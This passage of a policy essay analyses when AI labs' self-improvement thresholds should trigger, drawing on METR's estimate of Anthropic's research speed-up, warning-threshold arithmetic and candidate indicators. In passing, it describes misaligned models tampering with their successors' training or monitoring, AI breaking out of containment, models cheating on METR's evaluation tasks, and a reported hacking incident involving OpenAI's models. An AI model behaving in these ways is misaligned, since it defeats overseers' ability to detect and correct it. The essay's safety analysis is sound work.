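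But most of the researchers involved thought that the crossing had not happened by July. Whether it had depends partly on how the acceleration developed, and an average of 1.9x over a year doesn't settle that. Two invented cases produce the same average:

- The pace jumps to 1.9x in October 2025 and stays there. It never reaches 2x, so there is no crossing on the observed pace and no recognition lag.
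- The pace rises steadily from 1x in October 2025 to 2.8x a year later. It passes 2x around May 2026, about six months before the determination. If it keeps rising at the same rate, the company makes about 15 months of baseline progress before it recognises the crossing.

These cases compare the pace only with Anthropic's past, and the policy's other conditions could move the date. There is some evidence for each case. Rodriguez describes a graph of test scores that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which fits a single jump. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and gave this as a reason its estimate might be too low.

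The 118 days are therefore a conditional figure, and nobody has established that Anthropic recognised the crossing late. But METR could not rule out a crossing in July even after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. A developer whose safeguards depend on knowing the date of a crossing would have waited at least that long and still not known it.

### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Public data alone give much weaker support for a doubling. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

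Those models are also the kind of evidence Todd was waiting for in the spring to rule out a fluke. When the newest ones finished training, only Anthropic and METR had their scores. Because outsiders see the models later, the public trend can look steady while a company accelerates.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found an acceleration in public data and attributed it to reasoning models. That explanation doesn't fit the timing of the 1.9x acceleration well, because the 1.9x is relative to METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and already includes the arrival of those models. Improvements to reasoning models could still have contributed.

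A stronger objection to the index is that the AECI mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, which AI companies can train their models on particularly well. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing, may have been slower. METR acknowledged that the index could exaggerate the real improvement for this reason, and it was less sure how far the acceleration extended to tasks that are harder to specify. But it also found that growth in the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. The index therefore supports the claim that progress had sped up better than the claim that its speed had exactly doubled.

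The redactions are harder to weigh. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Other critics doubted that METR could act as a check on Anthropic, because it needs the company's cooperation. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

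McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but the redactions also prevent the people who most doubt it from seeing evidence that might change their minds.

In the same month as Anthropic's share sale, METR found that the company had publicly understated the acceleration. This was not what Anthropic wanted to hear, which weakens the criticism of METR's independence. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Both organisations had seen the internal data, and both concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The size of the effect is still disputed.

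### Did the word "expect" help?

In November Anthropic used the provision that lets it count an expected doubling. It declared the threshold met without waiting for another year of data or designating any model as exceeding it. In this respect, the threshold was not retroactive. Under a rule that counted only observed progress, Anthropic could have cited METR's 1.9x and said it was still below the threshold.

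But the provision may not have given much warning. If the pace was 1.9x on the day of the determination and doubled every six months, as in the earlier examples, it would have reached 2x in about two weeks. Slower growth would have meant a longer warning, and if AI's own contribution was closer to 1.6x, the company may have had a few months. Anthropic did not disclose how large a speed-up it expected, when, or which future models it had in mind.

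The policy also did not require Anthropic to act as soon as it expected some acceleration. McCandlish's account shows that the company anticipated faster progress early enough in 2026 to arrange an outside assessment of it. The policy had included the word "expect" since April, but expecting some acceleration is different from expecting a doubling. The account therefore does not show that Anthropic ignored its own rule, which leaves a lot of room to anticipate faster progress without having to act.

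Outsiders can't judge whether November was the right time. METR said the redactions prevented it from describing, among other things, "forecasts of metrics for future models". Those forecasts are probably the most relevant evidence for a determination based on expectations.

### After the determination

When Anthropic disclosed its determination, it said that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that further reports would follow. McCandlish had promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of how fast the company was progressing and where it stood under the policy.

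On 30 November Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was to improve the model's security and alignment. He also wrote that today's AI cannot build its own successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic planned to review it in January and extend it if necessary. At 1.9 times the baseline pace, a company would normally make about 11 weeks of baseline progress in six weeks, although research doesn't stop completely when pretraining does.

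Outsiders know less about where OpenAI stands against its own thresholds, because METR assessed only Anthropic. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026 but did not announce that it had reached Critical. A company with a speed-up like Anthropic's could double its pace of progress and still be well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI has said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

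## How far ahead of the dangerous capability must a threshold fire?

When Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, it may have been only weeks away from the doubling it anticipated. Whether a few weeks is enough depends on how long a company needs to protect its models and how fast the models improve in the meantime.

### The case for acting beforehand

The argument against retroactive thresholds starts from a danger level, a speed-up or ability that a company should not reach without certain safeguards. It has four premises:

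1. The company needs time to put the safeguards in place once it decides to.
2. It also needs time to recognise that it has reached the danger level.
3. Its AI keeps improving during both delays.
4. Some of the harm that can happen in the meantime is irreversible.

If these premises hold, a company that waits for proof will spend some time above the danger level without protection, and the damage from that period may be permanent. A company therefore has to start work on safeguards before reaching the danger level.

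Safeguards may take a long and unpredictable time to develop because some may depend on research breakthroughs. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from September 2023, warned that its higher safety levels might require such breakthroughs, for example to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. Faster research may also make existing safeguards harder to maintain. According to @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects rapid retraining to increase the work of filtering data, isolating models and monitoring them, which makes mistakes and gaps more likely.

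The strongest reason for a threshold to fire early is that some harm done before a company's safeguards are ready can't be undone, so recognising the danger late could be disastrous. For example, a company can't recover stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief can keep copying them. Google DeepMind, as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describes the risk from AI that accelerates AI research as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. One theft could let a less careful developer use the stolen model to accelerate its own research.

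Compromised successor models are a less clear-cut case. An AI system with unintended goals might tamper with the training of the next model to give it the same goals. The company could in principle go back to an older model and start again, but it would have to notice the tampering and know when it began. If the compromised model had also helped to build the monitoring tools, the company might not notice.

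The argument depends less on the premise that AI keeps improving. Even if progress stopped at the danger level, the company would be unprotected until its safeguards were ready. Continued improvement makes this period more dangerous and determines how early the company has to start preparing the safeguards.

A company that stops development when it recognises that it has reached the danger level, as OpenAI promises to do at its Critical level, already has a dangerous model by then. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's policy, raises this objection and argues that the company should halt when further development could plausibly take a model to Critical. A model can be stolen or cause harm during training, before anyone has finished testing it. The first version required safeguards if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical, but allowed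 development to continue if those safeguards reduced the remaining risk to High. The commentary objects that nobody knows whether training such a model is safe.

The same commentary notes that OpenAI's High and Critical levels often seem very close together in time or ability. A lower level gives useful warning only if models reach it long enough before the higher one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi raises a related worry about persuasion, which OpenAI had decided to handle outside the framework. He argues that a company must evaluate a risk long before it becomes a problem, or it may put off the work until it is too late.

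### Calculating the warning threshold

The warning threshold has to be low enough that the company can recognise it and finish its safeguards before research reaches the danger level:

warning threshold = danger level − growth expected over (recognition lag + safeguard lead time)

Suppose the danger level is a research speed-up of 5x, recognition takes 4 months and the safeguards take another 8, for a total delay of 12 months. These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI uses 5x, but nobody has shown that danger begins there.

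If the speed-up doubles every six months, it doubles twice in 12 months:

5 ÷ 2^(12/6) = 1.25x

Subtracting the expected growth of 3.75 from 5 also gives 1.25, so the company has to start on its safeguards when research is only a quarter faster than the baseline.

This growth pattern can't extend far into the past. It implies that research was running at exactly the baseline rate two months before it reached 1.25x, and at half that rate six months earlier. It is more natural to assume that only AI's contribution grows exponentially. At 1x AI contributes nothing, so the contribution is the excess over 1. At the danger level the excess is 4. If it doubles every five months, then

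1 + 4 ÷ 2^(12/5) ≈ 1.8x

The total delay matters a great deal in both cases:

| Recognition lag plus safeguard lead time | Speed-up doubles every 6 months | Excess over 1 doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1x | 3.3x |
| 6 months | 2.5x | 2.7x |
| 12 months | 1.25x | 1.8x |
| 18 months | Below 1x | 1.3x |

A result below 1x means the company would have to start before AI had sped up its research at all. The first row also applies to a company that stops development as soon as it recognises the warning. Research then advances only during the four-month recognition lag, so the company can set its warning threshold above 3x. However, it has to halt development for eight months while it builds the safeguards, an interruption it could shorten by starting earlier.

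### Can anyone measure 1.25x?

A speed-up low enough to serve as a warning may be too small to measure reliably. METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic had a confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, even though METR had 11 weeks with the company's internal data. With the same proportional uncertainty, an estimate of 1.25x would have an interval from about 1x to 1.8x, so evaluators couldn't rule out that AI had made no difference.

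At 1.8x, the interval would run from about 1.4x to 2.6x. If the excess over 1x doubles every five months, research takes about ten months to go from 1.4x to 2.6x. The uncertainty would use up most of the 12 months that the threshold was meant to provide.

The company also has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting. If it waits until the whole interval is above 1.8x, it will act when its central estimate reaches about 2.2x, three and a half months later than planned. If it acts as soon as the top of the interval passes 1.8x, a central estimate of 1.2x is enough. If it did the same with a threshold of 1.25x, it would raise the alarm even at a central estimate of exactly 1x.

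The Institute for Security and Technology, which has received an initial grant of $875,000 to study the governance of self-improving AI, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. A measured speed-up is still useful evidence, but it can't be the only trigger if the safeguards take a year to build.

### Davidson's two levels

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress...* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought proposed a rule with a danger level and two earlier warning signs. He called the paper a rough research note.

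Davidson's danger level is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software here covers everything that improves AI without more computing power, including algorithms, data, prompts and the tools that let a model act as an agent. If the company used to halve the compute needed to train a given model every 12 months, it would now do so every 4 months. That is an eightfold gain in a year, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in that time with no extra training compute. He expects this speed-up to require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks, so the models being improved would already be very capable.

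He focuses on software because rapid software progress would weaken two things that now discourage companies from racing. Companies have to wait for new chips and investment, and each can estimate a rival's progress from how much computing power the rival owns.

Davidson would have a company pause development when it sees either of two warning signs, unless it already has protective measures:

- **Observed acceleration.** The company makes three years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is a plausible cause. If AI is very likely the cause, one year of progress in six months is enough.
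- **Research ability.** AI can carry out enough AI research tasks autonomously that it might soon make software progress 3x faster.

The long observation period reduces the chance that a lucky run of discoveries triggers the threshold. Davidson wants companies to measure their progress every two months, to use staff surveys and controlled trials if the cause is unclear, and to pause at least temporarily while they investigate.

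But the long period also makes this sign late. Suppose, as before, that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every five months. By the time a company has made three years of progress in 18 months, its current speed-up is about 3.7x, well above the 18-month average, which includes many slower months. It passed Davidson's danger level of 3x about two months earlier. With the six-month version, the current speed-up is about 2.5x, and the company has about two months left before it reaches 3x. If it measures every two months, the wait for the next measurement could use up almost all of that time.

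Davidson recognises that observed acceleration gives too little warning if progress speeds up suddenly, and he added the sign based on research ability for that case. The test for this sign only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace of research would be very unlikely to fail it, so it doesn't have to measure how much a model would speed up research. For example, a company might give a model ten research tasks and argue that a model that completes fewer than five is no threat. Such a test can work before anyone has used the model for research, so it has to provide most of the warning in a fast acceleration.

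An easy test will sometimes make a company pause when its model is harmless. Davidson suggests that the company then give a few employees access to the model and measure how much more productive they become. If it decides to continue, it should review the decision every month for six months and prepare a new test that would make it pause again.

The protective measures he considers most important address the irreversible harms directly. A company would need security good enough to keep its own AI systems from breaking out and a well-resourced state from stealing the weights. It would also need enough alignment work, restrictions on what its AI can do and internal monitoring to prevent a model from corrupting its successors. A responsible outside organisation would have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI rapidly.

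Davidson is less sure of his other suggestions, which include a limit on how fast the company may improve its models, governance that can put the public interest above shareholder value, and better forecasts of software progress. He also suggests using more than twice as much compute to run AI on alignment research as on improving capabilities.

### Anthropic's safety buffer of 2023

Anthropic's first policy already used a warning threshold, but it measured the distance to danger in effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better methods. Anthropic designed its tests to detect a model while its effective compute was still about a sixth of the level of concern. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources.

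The size of the buffer follows from the test interval. In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level at one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. The sixfold buffer then leaves a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) for progress during testing. The buffer did not have to cover the time to build safeguards, because Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready.

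A buffer of this kind covers less time when progress speeds up. If a company's effective compute grows 9x a year, a sixfold increase takes almost ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81x a year and the same increase takes less than five months. The time left for testing in the worst case falls from about two months to one. Tests run at every fourfold increase would happen twice as often, but evaluators would have half as long to finish each one.

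Anthropic also planned to write a new test before resuming training if the old one proved too cautious. If a model turned out to have passed the danger level already, the company would immediately restrict access to the weights and consider deleting them. It acknowledged that faster progress at higher levels might require a larger buffer or more frequent tests.

The policy did not apply this buffer to research speed-ups. Its detailed thresholds covered catastrophic misuse and a model's ability to copy itself, and it listed autonomous AI research only as an early guess at what a later safety level might involve. Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, but the buffer is still a useful precedent because a developer accepted in writing that its tests should trigger before a model became dangerous.

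### Would early warnings cause too many false alarms?

A warning threshold low enough to be useful will often give false alarms. Suppose each measurement has a 5% chance of showing an acceleration that isn't there. With six independent measurements a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. After two or three false alarms, managers may stop taking the warnings seriously.

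Preparation can also turn out to be unnecessary when the measurement is right, because the acceleration stops before it becomes dangerous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in METR's 2025 survey of forecasters, the median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting. If the chance of danger is 8%, preparing makes sense as long as it costs less than 8% of the loss it would prevent. The danger would still not arrive in 92% of cases, so a company could be right to prepare every time and look as though it usually overreacts.

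After METR's report on Anthropic, some people in AI safety wrote that they felt physically ill, while others questioned the rigour of the findings. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a problem, ban progress in fields such as biomedicine, and ignore economic growth and national security. It compares this to the climate movement, part of which, it argues, moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

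This is a good reason to keep the first response small. A company that reaches a warning threshold of 1.25x can improve its security and start designing stronger monitoring without stopping research, and much of this security and monitoring work will be useful even if the alarm is false. A long pause needs stronger evidence. The essay supports laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development, and the same timing problem applies to those laws, because a company has to start building the means of control before it loses control.

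Repeated false alarms create a further risk, even when the response to each one is small. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, the company could replace a test that proved too cautious with a harder one. Each replacement may be reasonable, but several of them could bring the warning level close to the danger level. A company can reduce this risk by recalculating how much warning time the new test gives whenever it changes one.

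### Will companies keep to a fixed line?

Companies can also undermine a threshold on purpose. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that a developer could adjust a model or its safeguards until the score falls just below the threshold, without making the model much safer. If the threshold measures research speed-up, managers could get a similar result by choosing a favourable index or baseline.

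A company could also change the threshold itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to train stronger models outpaced its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It foresaw loosening its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, but it also said from the start that it would revise the policy. By February 2026 it had made a "comprehensive rewrite", according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its version list, and that July it made its threshold for research acceleration stricter as its own speed-up approached 2x. Davidson's proposal would also let a company exceed its limit on the pace of progress if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and each company may think its rivals fit that description.

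Even a company that keeps its threshold may disagree with outsiders about whether a model has crossed it. In July 2026 several safety experts said a hacking incident appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached the company's Critical level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI did not announce that a model had met the cybersecurity threshold until 1 September, more than five weeks later.

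These problems affect late thresholds at least as much as early ones. A model that reaches the danger level is probably at its most valuable to the company, so the pressure to reinterpret the rule is strongest then. An early threshold that requires only preparation is easier to honour. A written threshold also helps outsiders notice changes by comparing versions, but it can't force a company to keep its promise.

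### What if feedback is weak?

If AI contributes little to its own improvement, the speed-up will grow slowly and a late warning will do less harm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues provides the most detailed support for this objection. The paper analyses when the acceleration of AI progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff or training compute.

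In the model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers to find still better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The economists estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on AI at about 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch's capabilities index (ECI) and treating each extra point as multiplying capability by about 2.7. On these figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

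The remaining quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At 15%, seven points would roughly triple research effort, just enough to replace the yearly growth in staff and computing power that has sustained progress so far.

The economists then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift in productivity, which over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. The true figure may be lower still, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and research also depends on compute. With the exponent of 0.55 for labour that Kwa used, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by only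 about 5% a point.

The paper gives several reasons why the loop might remain weak. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or better algorithms may work only with larger training runs. AI may get better at narrow skills that automated tests can check, but not at deciding what to research. It may also speed up progress only briefly. If software already runs at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on parts that AI can't improve as easily.

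However, the 15% figure is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The economists use 3x a year, an estimate for pre-training alone. They also list an estimate of 10x a year for the whole of training, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. An estimate of 1.5x a year for small models raises the requirement to about 42%. In a note for METR, also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

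The estimate is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and the economists think the gain per point is rising. Their calculation leaves out an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing power. Research can also speed up considerably without meeting their condition, and progress at a steady 2x halves the time available for safeguards.

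If the danger level stays at 5x and the total delay at 12 months, but feedback is weak and the excess over 1x doubles only every 20 months, the formula's warning threshold rises from 1.8x to about 3.6x. The objection is therefore correct if the company knows that growth is slow. But if the company assumes slow growth and the excess doubles every five months, research passes the danger level three months after reaching 3.6x. The company then has nine months without adequate safeguards, and by the end of them research is running at about 15 times the baseline rate. If it instead sets the threshold at 1.8x and growth is slow, its safeguards are ready about three years early.

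## Which indicators could give warning in time?

A company that needs a year to build its safeguards has to start while research is still well below twice its normal speed. Nobody can reliably measure a speed-up that small, so the company has to watch something else. A good indicator would change before research speeds up, remain measurable at the level where the company should act, and let outsiders check the reading. So far, no single indicator meets all three criteria.

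### Time horizons

The most concrete proposal uses METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and compared the times with AI models' success on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

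Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a k of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks.

The forum post that criticises OpenAI's fivefold threshold proposes halting development once an independent body measures a 50% horizon of more than two months. Its author chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The author admits the number is somewhat arbitrary but argues that a concrete commitment matters more.

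In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, a figure that Anthropic also cites. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, so the remaining distance is

log₂(330 ÷ 16) ≈ 4.4 doublings

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and other estimates are closer to 4. At those rates, 4.4 doublings take 15 to 18 months, and a model would cross the line between June and September 2027.

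The proposal's author expected this to take about two years. At 3.5 months per doubling, two years allows almost seven doublings. That would fit a starting point of under three hours, or a reading of "two months" as about 1,460 hours, counted around the clock, which is 6.5 doublings from 16 hours. METR counts working time, so 15 to 18 months is the better projection. A company would need to choose between working time and calendar time before adopting the rule, because that choice alone moves the date by more than seven months.

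Even the earlier date may be too late. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9x in October 2026, when the same trend implies a horizon of only 54 to 64 hours. *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that doubling research speed would require horizons of about six months, in early 2028. If the part of the speed-up above 1x doubled every five months from October, as in the earlier example, research would be running at 3.8x to 4.9x when the horizon reached two months, and a danger level of 5x would be less than three months away. Twelve months of warning would have required a threshold set at a horizon of 40 to 50 hours, or about one working week.

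#### The limits of METR's tasks

METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used in the spring. To locate a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks that it usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If a model completes nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and one or two results can change the estimate substantially. Longer tasks take a lot of time to calibrate. Having three people each attempt ten 330-hour tasks would take 9,900 hours, or about five person-years of work.

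Cheating makes the readings still less certain. In June 2026 METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures may ignore tasks the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, more than the whole distance from 16 hours to two months. If the trend held, it would cross the proposed line more than a year later on the lower figure and about a month later on the higher one.

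The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the crossing date by four or five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rule based on how fast the horizon grows would therefore be more robust than one based on its level, but it would need results from several models and so would again require an observation window.

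Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from a growth rate that includes the 2-to-30-minute range may overstate how quickly models will progress from tasks that take people days to tasks that take months.

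METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help with the ceiling on what its tests can measure, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Outsiders can repeat such tests on any model they can use, but not on the unreleased models that a company uses for its own research.

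### Tests of research skill

A test made up of research work should be a better indicator of a coming speed-up than a general set of software tasks. But such tests saturate, meaning that they can no longer separate strong models. According to Anthropic, models went from a success rate of roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, with tests that should have lasted for years saturating within months. A company whose threshold depends on one of these tests may have to replace the test before the threshold matters.

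Anthropic's CoBench can still measure further improvement. The company puts the mark for full automation at 85%, and its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. If each new model added the same 12.5 points, the mark would be 1.8 steps beyond Model 2. But gains often shrink near the top of a test, so it may be better to compare odds. Mythos 5 had about one success per failure and Model 2 had 1.7, while the mark requires 5.7. If each new model multiplied the odds by the same factor, the mark would be 2.4 steps beyond Model 2.

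However, full automation is the wrong level for a warning. The August 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed Model 2 also contained private figures, from which METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97x. A CoBench threshold meant to come before a doubling would therefore have to be below 62.8%. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on Model 2 without Anthropic's permission.

A test result can sound reassuring because of what the company compares it with. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to accelerate AI research was "in line with current trends". METR's outside testing was consistent with this. But if the trend is accelerating, a model that stays on it can still bring the company closer to the threshold.

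Tests of judgement may stay useful for longer. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models still have a lot of room to improve on such tasks, and an outside group can run the tests. But they would have given no warning of Anthropic's acceleration, because research there sped up while people still supplied the judgement. They are better suited to detecting a later stage, when AI starts choosing what to research.

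### How much of the work AI does

Records of a company's own work avoid the gap between a test and real research. Anthropic bases its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research is led by AI, on such records. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 documents and Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

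The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough to detect despite considerable measurement error, but it may not have come before the speed-up. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, when AI presumably led almost none of the work. The index could still have given warning of AI's own contribution, since Anthropic attributes the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI. Readings from one company over six months are too few to tell yet whether it did.

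The index is also hard to predict. If it gains another 25 points in six months, AI will lead 51% of the work in February 2027. If the odds instead grow by the same factor as before, the share will exceed 92% by then. A company at 26% with a threshold of 50% could therefore reach it in about six months, or in less than two.

Business Today reports that Anthropic itself cautions that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. A new version of Claude might, for instance, rate the same tasks more generously, which would raise the index even if nothing at the company had changed. Anthropic could detect this by rerating old tasks with each new grader. An outsider with access to the records could also check a random sample by hand. With 200 equally weighted tasks, the margin of error on a share of 26% is about 6 points, which is small enough to confirm a rise from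 1%. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the index, with third parties validating it.

#### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks that its researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company explained that an AI classifier judges the outcomes and that it leaves out uncertain cases. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration*, gave success rates for agents working on their own:

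| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If the hardest kind of work limits the pace of research, a rising average may be a weak indicator of a coming speed-up.

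Fitting METR's curve to the four rates in the table gives a rough time horizon for real work at OpenAI. If tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. A threshold based on time horizons therefore needs a specified success rate, because the same data can show rapid growth at one rate and almost none at another.

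In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also arrives at an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and gives nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. This is a strong argument against reading a two-month horizon literally, but a weaker one against acceleration, because AI may not need long horizons to speed up research a good deal. METR found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled while people were still directing the work.

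OpenAI's success rates seem to have risen ahead of any large speed-up in its finished models. The rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. But according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 1.17 times as fast, and the two figures cover different models and periods. We won't know until later models arrive whether the success rates are an early sign of a speed-up or measure work that doesn't limit progress.

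The choice of tasks can distort the success rates in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which lowers the rate. Researchers may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which raises it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

Activity counts are even weaker evidence. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI had measured running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same distinction. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but so much new computing power had become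 available that the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

In November OpenAI also reported what its researchers would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. With the exponents Kwa used, losing 40% of the staff would slow research as much as losing a 1.32x speed-up, while losing 30% of the compute would be like losing a speed-up of only 1.17x. These answers are still self-reports, but unlike a question about speed, a question about a trade makes people consider what AI is worth.

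### Company records and forecasts

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for how much AI research companies have automated and how well people still oversee it. They argue that the metrics work best in combination, since none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Benchmarks of AI research skill are among the easiest to run, and the paper classes them as leading indicators, but warns that they may not show how far away automation is. Several of the other metrics use records that a company already has or could easily keep:

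| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| AI permission lists | AI may take important actions without human review | Among the easiest ways to start tracking oversight |
| Researchers' use of time | People spend less time on tasks AI has taken over | Needs time-tracking software and care with privacy |
| Distribution of compute | More compute goes to running AI inside the company | Outsiders can make estimates from public sources |
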